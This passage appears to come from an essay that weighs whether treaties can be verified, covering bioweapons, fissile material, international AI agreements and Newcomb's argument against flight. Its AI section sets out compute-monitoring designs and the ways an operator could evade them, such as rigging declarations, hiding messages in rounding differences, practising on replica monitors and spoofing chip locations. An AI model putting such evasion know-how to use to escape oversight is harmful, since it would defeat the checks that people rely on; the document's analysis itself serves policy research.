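The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment with no plausible use in vaccine research, including chambers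 for testing explosive release. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

The convention did nothing to expose this programme for well over a decade, but visitors who knew where to look recognised it fairly quickly. GAO's *Arms Control*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's auditors, expressed hope that a new arrangement for visits among Russia, Britain and the United States might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. The three governments never agreed on access to military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

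In Iraq, UN inspectors had far greater powers, which the Security Council imposed after the Gulf War of 1991. They visited the main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, that year but could not prove what it was. Their breakthrough came from paperwork showing that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. After a senior official defected in August, it admitted loading them into weapons.

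Sceptics can fairly point out that this took four years, with rights of access that no country would accept in a treaty. Inspectors also struggled to confirm that the weapons were gone. Iraq could not document the destruction of everything it had made, and the United States and Britain went to war in 2003 partly over stocks that nobody found.

### The VEREX study

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures, from satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications to sampling, interviews and medical examination of staff. The experts agreed that no single measure could settle whether a country was breaking the ban. They also agreed that some measures would strengthen the convention, and that some could work better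 in combination than separately.

The group assessed only five combinations of the 21 measures, which can form 210 pairs and about two million sets of all sizes. It stressed that it was not proposing any of the five as a verification system. It also left open which microbes, and in what amounts, should count as suspicious, although many of the measures depend on an agreed list.

Three governments tested whether inspections would expose company secrets. The Netherlands and Canada carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain carried out one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality. The trials are useful evidence against the objection about secrets, but friendly visits to honest plants can't show whether inspectors would catch a cheat.

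### The American rejection of 2001

From 1995 a larger negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, worked on a legally binding protocol to the convention. Its mandate, reproduced in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures that were reliable and cost-effective but also as non-intrusive as possible. The resulting draft combined declarations of certain facilities, routine visits, and investigations when one country suspected another. Its supporters mainly wanted governments that were considering a violation to be less confident that they could hide it.

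By 25 July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had spoken in favour of working from the chairman's draft. That day Mahley rejected the draft on behalf of the United States. He argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk. American analysts had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Whitehair and Brugger reported that the talks then collapsed. The talks might have failed anyway, because some other delegations wanted the protocol to abolish export controls.

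Mahley's case against routine visits is strong. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 100 a year at random. They would have a 1% chance of visiting a secret weapons laboratory at one of those sites in any year and less than a 10% chance over ten years, and they might not recognise it if they did. But this arithmetic doesn't apply to investigations that start from a tip or a suspicious import record, which is how outsiders uncovered the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

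Mahley also claimed that "no modification" of the draft's mechanisms would make them work. He had studied mechanisms modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, and in the same speech he called for new approaches. His claim therefore covered one family of methods, the limitation Lipton warned about. At a House hearing on 10 July, recorded in Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), another witness, Leonard, thought the protocol was clearly imperfect but believed that completing it would make the United States safer.

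The objection persisted after the Bush administration. In December 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* reported that the Obama administration's strategy also avoided a verification protocol.

### How much technical work went into it

VEREX met for a total of eight weeks over eighteen months. The Ad Hoc Group spent six and a half years on the protocol, but most of that was negotiation. Outside government, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, produced a technical study of biological weapons control in the mid-1990s. There seems to be no published total for spending on research into verifying the convention, and no sign of a programme comparable to Project Vela in seismology. The United States has spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence since 2001, mainly to detect attacks and treat their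 victims, though inspectors could use some of the results, such as better analysis of DNA in samples.

This was a weak attempt, so its failure is poor evidence that verification is impossible. The overlap between peaceful and military work, which more research may not remove, is better evidence for the sceptics.

Interest in verification has revived somewhat. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying the convention. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI could search genetic data for signs of engineered organisms. In a sequel, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn that a violator could also use AI to predict what the monitors would miss.

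Diplomacy is slower. In 2022 BWC members created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) still treats verification as a subject for recommendations. At the August 2026 session, delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. They then had five negotiating days left to finish the report for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

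### Lewis on AI and biological weapons

In August 2026, after researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, some people called for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, called such proposals "disconnected from reality". In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that an agreement requires parties that see the same threat, agree to do something about it, and are few in number. Lewis thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis created a shared view of the threat from nuclear weapons and that nothing has done so for AI. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and each extra participant makes a deal harder.

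Lewis also raises the familiar problem of verification, recalling that early negotiators considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can grow biological weapons. He argues that AI makes weapons easier to design but not easier to use, since a disease may also infect the attacker. He thinks a new agreement would be premature and would rather add to existing ones.

This is plausible as a description of politics in 2026. But it is mostly a political claim, and Lewis's own example shows how quickly one crisis can change what governments will sign. His verification argument is about secret state laboratories, whereas an AI agreement could be less ambitious. *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, by Heslop and Keep, proposes that Washington and Beijing start with AI systems that could help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons, which neither government wants. Each would have a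 reason to keep such help out of its own public models whatever the other did, and each could test the other's public models without sending inspectors.

This reply has limits, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they can download. Testing public models also reveals nothing about secret ones, and checking those would require some way to monitor data centres. Still, the agreement it describes doesn't depend on finding hidden fermenters. Lewis's point about attackers infecting themselves is also weaker than it looks, because anthrax barely spreads from person to person, and letters containing it killed five people in the United States in 2001. Lewis's preference for building on existing agreements would mean returning to the Geneva talks, where progress has been slow for decades.

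### Audit record: the Biological Weapons Convention

- Exact claim: that no inspection system, however intrusive, can give reliable information about whether a country is making biological weapons.
- Support: the overlap between peaceful and military work, the thousands of possible sites, the speed of regrowth, and the Soviet programme's long concealment. No theorem is involved.
- Dedicated effort: eight weeks of VEREX meetings, a few trial inspections, some independent studies, and over six years of mostly diplomatic work on a protocol. There was no known research programme on the scale of Vela.
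- Present status: well supported for random visits. Inspections guided by intelligence and trade records worked slowly in Iraq, and nobody has tried them under a treaty on biological weapons. The convention still has no inspection system.

### Fissile material and the question of purpose

Fissile material for bombs comes from enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for an "internationally and effectively verifiable" treaty to ban producing such material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, adopted that wording as its mandate in 1995, and the United States supported it for nine years.

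In July 2004 the American representative announced that a policy review had raised serious doubts that "realistic, effective verification" of a fissile material ban was achievable (Sanders, 2004, *U.S. Proposals to the Conference on Disarmament*). The United States still wanted the ban, and in 2006 it proposed a draft treaty with no international inspections.

In *The United States and the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2007), Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, gave the official reasoning. He compared the proposed ban with the existing safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. Finding undeclared material in one of those countries establishes a violation, but in a country that already has nuclear weapons it would only start an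 inquiry. The ban would not cover existing stocks and would allow new production for purposes such as submarine fuel, so inspectors would have to show when and why the material was made. They could not always determine its age, and they would be working around weapons sites where the host country had secrets to protect.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts from sixteen countries, presented a technical reply in Geneva in May 2008. The panel's paper, *A Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty and its Verification* (2008), proposes methods for five verification tasks in nuclear-armed states.

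| Task | Proposed method | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a closed plant stays closed | Satellites, cameras, seals, surprise visits | Samples may reveal details of past production |
| Rule out secret production at a military nuclear site | "Managed access", with sensitive items out of view | The host has a say in what inspectors see |
| Check a working reprocessing plant | Flow measurements, surprise visits, annual clean-outs | Inspectors cannot verify the design of a plant already running |
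| Check a working enrichment plant | Enrichment monitors, wipe samples, dating of particles | Old particles of highly enriched uranium remain |
| Check surplus weapon material and submarine fuel | A detector that shows only a red or green light | The uranium version was still in development in 2008 |

Reprocessing plants would be the most expensive to check, at about $20 million each for setup and $1 million a year. The panel thought the whole system might cost less than the IAEA's existing safeguards budget. The agency spent $115 million on safeguards in 2007, according to IPFM (2009). Of the 28 enrichment and reprocessing plants in nuclear-armed states, 12 were already under safeguards or due to be offered for them.

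These proposals answer much of Ford's case about known plants. They help less with secret enrichment at unknown sites, where the plants can be small. But the safeguards that governments already rely on in countries without nuclear weapons have the same problem. A South African contribution to the panel's presentation argued that if nobody can verify the ban, nobody can verify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either. Ford's distinction between the two tasks weakens that argument but does not refute it.

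Whether a ban can be verified depends largely on what counts as "effective" verification. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, cited a standard from the American negotiator Paul Nitze that requires detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the cheat its benefit. By that standard, Ford conceded, a treaty limited to the eight or so nuclear-armed states might have "a fighting chance", since 30 extra Chinese warheads would not upset the strategic balance. The panel's own figures for Russian highly enriched uranium were uncertain by 300 tonnes, enough for about 12,000 weapons at 25 kg each. Material for a few more bombs would be hard to find in such a stock, but would also matter less. Ford expected a worldwide treaty to be harder to verify, because one or two bombs matter a great deal in a country that has none, though most such countries already accept IAEA safeguards.

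### Did any finding change between 2004 and 2009?

In 2009 President Obama pledged to seek a verifiable treaty, as Meerburg and von Hippel report in *Complete Cutoff*. On 29 May the Conference on Disarmament agreed a negotiating mandate, according to UNIDIR's *A Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*. In July, Ford complained that the new administration had not explained why the earlier conclusion was wrong.

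No published technical finding seems to account for the reversal. Most of the methods in the panel's presentation were already known. American, Russian and IAEA experts had worked on the red-and-green-light detector between 1996 and 2002, before the United States declared verification unachievable in 2004, and managed access came from chemical weapons inspections. The American announcement had no obvious scientific trigger either. Sanders mentioned the recent exposure of Libya's secret nuclear programme and of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, but did not present them as the reason. American experts briefed delegations on their reasoning that September, as Scoop's *US Approach to the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2004) records. According to Arms Control Association (2005), the conclusion was that cheats would have little fear of discovery or punishment.

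The most likely explanation is that a new president was willing to accept more uncertainty, or valued a treaty more. The change doesn't show that the Bush administration's technical points were wrong. Ford wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Five Plus Three*, also in 2009, that nobody had yet offered clever ways around them. But the panel had offered several in Geneva the year before, so a sceptic needed to show why they would fail.

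The change of position produced no treaty. Pakistan blocked the talks, largely because it fears that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage in existing material. Pandey (2026) describes the treaty as deadlocked for over three decades. In May 2026 many governments were still asking for negotiations to begin, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*. The American under secretary of state for arms control did not mention the treaty when he set out his government's aims in Geneva that February, in a speech reproduced in DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

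### Audit record: the fissile material ban

- Exact claim: that no achievable mix of inspections and national intelligence could detect forbidden production in time to respond.
- Support: the difficulty of proving when and why somebody made the material, secrecy at weapons sites, large existing stocks, and the possibility of hidden plants. The claim rests on a government review, with no theorem behind it.
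- Dedicated effort: substantial but mostly borrowed, from decades of IAEA safeguards and the joint detector work of 1996 to 2002. The independent panel that worked on the ban itself began in 2006 with a five-year foundation grant.
- Present status: disputed. Methods exist for most known plants, while secret plants remain a serious problem. The US government dropped the claim in 2009 without publishing a technical reason, and political disagreement has prevented any full test.

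## Can an international AI agreement be verified?

An AI agreement would have to limit what computers calculate, which is even harder to observe than a fermenter or a centrifuge. Proposed rules apply to training, which sets the billions of numbers in a model, and to inference, which is running the finished model. They include a ban on training runs above a certain size, a requirement to run only models that have passed agreed safety tests, and a list of forbidden uses, such as help with making weapons. Sceptics doubt that anyone could check compliance, or that rival governments would accept the checks.

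### The sceptics' claims

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" for political reasons. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China "cannot accept" checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a model. It allows that a crisis might change this.

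Two other objections are technical. One is that software is easy to copy and hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive small enough to carry in a pocket. The other is that chips serve many purposes, so a data centre that answers customers' questions by day could train a new model at night. A further objection, that inspection exposes secrets, is partly technical and partly political, since it depends on what the instruments reveal and how much the inspected government minds.

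The copying objection is right about finished models, but training a leading model takes a large amount of physical equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Ten thousand such chips, at roughly 1.3 kilowatts each including cooling, draw 13 megawatts, about as much as a small town. An agreement can therefore target the chips. Someone with a stolen copy of a model could still run it on a single server, and none of the methods below would reliably detect that.

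### Assurance and exposure

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation of why arms control is rare, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI. On their account, an agreement is possible only if a state can reveal enough to assure its rival of compliance without revealing something the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. An inspector who visits every missile launcher, for example, can confirm how many there are, but also learns where they are, which would help the rival target them. Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because they would require more transparency than is safe.

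Daley thinks the problem is worse for AI because improving one part of a verification system can make another part worse. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set size and to let a joint secretariat check records of chip use. Fuller records give more assurance but reveal more about each government's strategy. If they trim the records to protect secrets, some doubt about compliance remains. Better AI analysis of the records would catch more cheating, but it would also extract more secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite any remaining doubt to demand more access, which starts the cycle again.

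This argument gives the direction of each effect but not its size. If each round of extra access halved the remaining doubt and exposed little, the cycle would lead to an agreement both sides could accept, but if each round exposed a lot, the talks would end. Daley doesn't claim to know which would happen, and describes monitoring of computing as promising.

Daley is firmer about motives: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Two countries that both expect to keep developing AI might each want early warning of what the other is doing, but a country that expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to give one. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon similarly find that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although the available technology also limited it.

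### Checking a declared data centre

Much of the technical work is on having machines do the inspecting and report only a verdict, so that a country can show it is complying without revealing sensitive information. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes one such scheme in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, published it in June as a working paper. For example, China might operate the data centre while the United States does the checking.

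The Chinese operator first declares what the chips are doing by listing which job each stretch of network traffic belongs to. The declaration proves nothing by itself, since a cheating operator would lie, but it commits the operator to a specific account that inspectors can then try to disprove.

The next devices are network taps, which sit on the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside. A tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from data so that nobody can work back from it to the data, or find other data that give the same string. The tap sends only the hashes to the Americans, and the operator keeps the traffic. An optical splitter sends the operator an identical copy of everything the tap transmits, so the Chinese side can confirm that no secrets are leaving.

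The taps prevent the operator from later changing the record of what went in and out. They don't show what the traffic meant, and they miss anything that travels by another route. Cankaya therefore calls for guards, inspections of the cabling, and sensors for stray radio or sound signals. Inference is easier to enclose than training, because a few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves. Training may require a secure perimeter around a whole cluster, or taps fast enough for the very large data flows between its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for such a gateway. The design addresses undeclared work on a known cluster but doesn't settle whether the declared work obeys the rules.

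The third step tests the declaration. The American verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside the Chinese facility. Each country supplies its own trusted machine for this set. Both machines check the traffic against the hashes, have the declared computation rerun, compare the results, and screen the job for forbidden uses. If neither machine finds a problem, little information beyond that result leaves the facility.

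An operator that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned. If the two countries' machines produce different results from each other, they release nothing and an investigation begins.

The duplication is necessary because neither country can trust the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The scheme avoids that problem because each side needs to trust only its own machine, some glass fibres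 and other parts simple enough for both to inspect.

### How much a random sample catches

Rerunning everything would take a second data centre, so the scheme relies on sampling. If the verifier checks a fraction f of all jobs and the operator lies about k of them, the chance of picking at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose the verifier checks one job in 10,000. An operator who makes one false declaration has a 0.01% chance of having that job checked. The chance that at least one false declaration is checked rises to 63% if there are 10,000 of them and 95% if there are 30,000. Secret training of a large model involves many millions of separate computations, so the sample would almost certainly include some of them, but it would almost certainly miss a single request for help with a nerve agent. Sampling is therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on large-scale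 training than to enforcing a list of forbidden uses, although Cankaya hopes to enforce both.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter a government that wants to avoid exposure. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A few on-site inspections were valuable under a nuclear test ban for the same reason. But a cheat can build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret, so the real probability of detection may be lower than estimated.

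Reruns are useful only if rerunning an honest job gives the same answer. AI chips do low-precision arithmetic in parallel, and the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. If verifiers have to tolerate such differences, a cheat can blame a mismatch on rounding or hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software down to the last bit, given certain details of how the job ran. This removes a serious objection for inference, but the same still has to be shown for training.

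False alarms are harder to deal with. If the machines rerun a million jobs a day and one in a million fails because of a stray hardware error, there will be about one alarm a day even if nobody cheats. Treating each as a violation would wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would let cheats blame hardware errors. Cankaya proposes agreed steps in which the operator discloses more and more until the cause is clear, but leaves the details for later. Daley's cycle could return here, since an operator may have to reveal secrets to clear itself of suspicion.

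A successful rerun also doesn't show that a job was permitted. The verifier still has to tell from the program whether a job declared as inference is actually training, and the operator has a strong incentive to make that difficult.

### Chips and projects outside the fence

All of this concerns data centres that the verifier knows about. To rule out secret ones, the parties would need an inventory of chips. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes two ways to keep one. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could start almost at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could show their location by answering timed signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. But a well-equipped state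 could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and send the reply from somewhere else.

An inventory shows where the known chips are, not what they compute. It also misses chips diverted before the count started or made in an unknown factory. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so their supply is much easier to track than the supply of fermenters.

Governments would depend largely on people to report whatever remains hidden. If 500 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is over 99%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its scale stayed hidden for years, which is a reason not to rely on such calculations. In a police state, each person's chance of reporting may be tiny, and the chances are not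 independent because fear keeps everyone silent at once.

National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites by satellite, intercept messages and recruit informants, with or without a treaty. But a rival has less reason to believe them than any other part of the verification system, because they can rarely show their evidence.

### What the main assessments found

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six approaches. Four have already come up: network taps, whistleblower programmes, intelligence, and security features built into the chips, of which the location check is a simple example. The fifth is interviewing staff, which is less useful if they can lie convincingly. The sixth uses analogue sensors such as power meters. If the meter readings imply that a data centre did 100 units of computing and its declared jobs account for 90, the operator has to explain the other 10. An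 operator could claim that its software is inefficient, so verifiers would need a good estimate of how much computing each job should take.

More advanced chip features could record a chip's activity directly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the current form of this protection does not work for jobs spread over many chips, and leading training runs use hundreds or thousands. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers the protection good enough for commercial secrets but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

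Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, and they outline a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. They say cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

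The most detailed assessment of different kinds of agreement is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must cover.

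| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
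| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues say that many AI agreements are verifiable today, which is true of those in the first three rows. But under those agreements countries share things, whereas the sceptics are mostly talking about agreements that restrict what countries do. The Oxford group agrees with the sceptics that agreements regulating data centres can't be verified now, but thinks they could be within a few years. Its plan resembles Cankaya's, except that the checking would take place in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

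Weapons are the group's main exception. An inspector cannot put a network tap on a drone in flight, and few armies would let a rival examine their targeting software. A software update could also change a weapon's behaviour the day after an inspection. The group expects political resistance to verifying weapons even with the best available methods.

MIRI similarly concludes that a verification system "seems possible". The unsolved problems it lists include faster algorithms, which let a country that cheats do more with fewer chips, and training spread over many sites. MIRI also thinks that evaluators cannot yet reliably measure what the most capable models can do. A treaty that allowed only models with harmless abilities would therefore be hard to verify even if inspectors could see every computation.

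These favourable assessments are less independent than they look. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker report and the Oxford one. Scher co-wrote the MIRI study and the Oxford report, and Scher and Mauricio Baker both commented on Cankaya's draft. Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make the assessments wrong, but it means their agreement is closer to one informed opinion than to three.

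### Tests so far

Some parts of these schemes have been tried in practice. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data. The demonstration shows that cooperative parties can do this with existing technology. Like the friendly inspections of vaccine plants in the 1990s, it doesn't show what would happen if one of them tried to cheat.

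Two pilots come closer to treaty conditions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (August 2026) says that Amodo, a British engineering firm, is building a system of network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a developer may not try very hard to defeat its own system. Amodo's account describes both projects as under way and reports no results on how well either system resists attack.

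Some proposals would periodically wipe the memory of a rack of chips to stop an operator from gradually building a secret model there. Amodo's first test of this was discouraging. A provable wipe reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough for a hundred copies of the trillion-weight model described earlier. Most of the leftover space seems to have been on storage drives, which designers could move out of the rack, so the problem may be more with the first design than with the idea.

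### Fifteen engineers

Very little work is being done on AI verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work on it full-time, in fewer than a dozen projects. He thinks total spending on technical research aimed at international agreements has been under £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. Milton runs Amodo and was asking the British government to invest in the field, so he benefits if it looks neglected, as he acknowledges. But the field would still be very small if the true figures were three times his estimates.

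For comparison, the seismology programme that the Berkner panel proposed in 1959 would have cost $18 million a year, or roughly $200 million in today's money. Milton's upper figure would have paid for about five weeks of it. Fifteen engineers are 2.5% of the roughly 600 people *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in technical AI safety research.

People working on verification have begun to organise. The Future of Life Institute initiated a workshop in Berkeley, reported in April 2026, that brought together about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits. They mostly agreed that a first working system should include declared workloads, devices added to existing data centres, and a separate cluster for checking. They also found that China had essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties. This is a problem for any scheme in which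 each country has to trust its own equipment, because China would need people able to build its own.

So little work has been done on verification that sceptics cannot point to a record of failure, and there are almost no attempts to update on in the earlier Bayes calculation. Optimists have no record of success to point to either, because most of their designs have never been tested against a capable opponent.

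### The calls for verification in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. It had more than 1,000 signatures at first and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs want a neutral body that can confirm that everyone is slowing down, because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals. Milton quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, making the same point about countries. Amodei would like a slower pace but finds it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with geopolitical rivals.

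In August the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. On the weekend of 12 September, several company leaders publicly called for slower development. Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to their models and internal records. The two governments that mattered most were not receptive. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026) reports that President Trump had indicated no interest and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thought China's position might change if its companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also called the science of verification "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what is technically possible.

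The American debate produced a domestic arrangement instead. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. Auditors chosen and paid by American companies will not reassure Beijing, but the audits may give people practice in checking what happens inside an AI laboratory.

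Researchers from the two countries have cooperated a little. On 24 November, a group including Chinese and Western scholars published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe verification methods of varying maturity and call for more research and testing with the authorities and industry. No large new funding for treaty verification seems to have followed Milton's August estimate.

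*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a pause on large-scale training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking on them with inspectors and satellites. This method is crude, but a large data centre is much easier to check when it is switched off than when it is running only permitted jobs. The shutdown would be enormously disruptive, since the same data centres serve more than a billion users. Better verification tools would let governments turn the machines back on, so they would give up less under an agreement and be more likely to reach one. Part of what people mean by "unverifiable", then, is that the checks available now would require giving up too much.

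### Audit record

- Exact claim: that rival states cannot reliably check each other's compliance with limits on training and using advanced AI. A separate political claim is that the United States and China will not accept the necessary checks.
- Support: the ease of copying software, the many uses of chips, the secrets that inspection could expose, the difficulty of finding hidden sites, and the lack of chips that both sides trust. No theorem rules out verification in general. The political claim rests on the present positions of the two governments.
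- Dedicated effort: about 15 full-time engineers and less than £15 million in total by August 2026, according to an interested party. Approaches include chip features, network taps, recomputation, power measurement and reporting by staff, but few of them have had adversarial tests.
- Present status: true today for detailed rules on data centres, with plausible designs that might change this within a few years. Well supported for AI-enabled weapons and for small-scale use of copied models. Weak for a complete shutdown of large known sites. The political claim has held so far, and a change of mind in Washington and Beijing could end it.

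## Past claims in physics and engineering: flight, atomic energy and hidden variables

It may take years to find out who is right about AI treaties, but physics and engineering have older impossibility claims whose outcomes are known. Some rested on an eminent scientist's judgement and others on a proof.

### Newcomb on flying machines

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, repeatedly argued that nobody would fly in a heavier-than-air machine without some great scientific discovery. His most quoted essay on the subject appeared on 22 October 1903 (Futility Closet, *Second Thoughts*, 2024), eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

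In the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb claimed that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. In his view, the proof of this was as strong as a proof about the physical world can get. He did allow that such flight might become possible with a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

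Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight goes up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to support twice as much. Small machines therefore have the advantage. In a September 1901 magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, he concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

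The arithmetic is right but leaves out speed. Lift grows with the area of the wing and with the square of its speed, so a machine twice as large can still fly if it goes about 41% faster. A jumbo jet carries roughly a hundred times as much weight per square metre of wing as the Wrights' machine did, and flies more than ten times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed mattered, because he explained in the same essay that a tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He also conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that the law applies only to machines of the same design, and that a designer could avoid it by, in effect, joining many small machines together. After that concession, his argument could still show that flight was difficult, but not that it was impossible.

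Newcomb also objected that an aeroplane stays up only while it moves, so the pilot could not slow down to land, and any engine failure would be fatal. Glider pilots had already dealt with both problems. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute describes how Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 successful glides between 1891 and 1896, the longest of about 1,200 feet, landing each time without an engine. Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, in a glider that was probably in bad condition. He had also found that curved wings gave three to seven times as much lift as flat ones at small angles, whereas Newcomb reasoned about a flat plane.

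An unmanned machine had flown years before Newcomb's prediction about the watchmaker. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model with wings about four metres across for more than half a mile. He wrote afterwards that he had finished demonstrating "the practicability of mechanical flight" (reproduced in Library of America's *From Into the Blue*, 2013).

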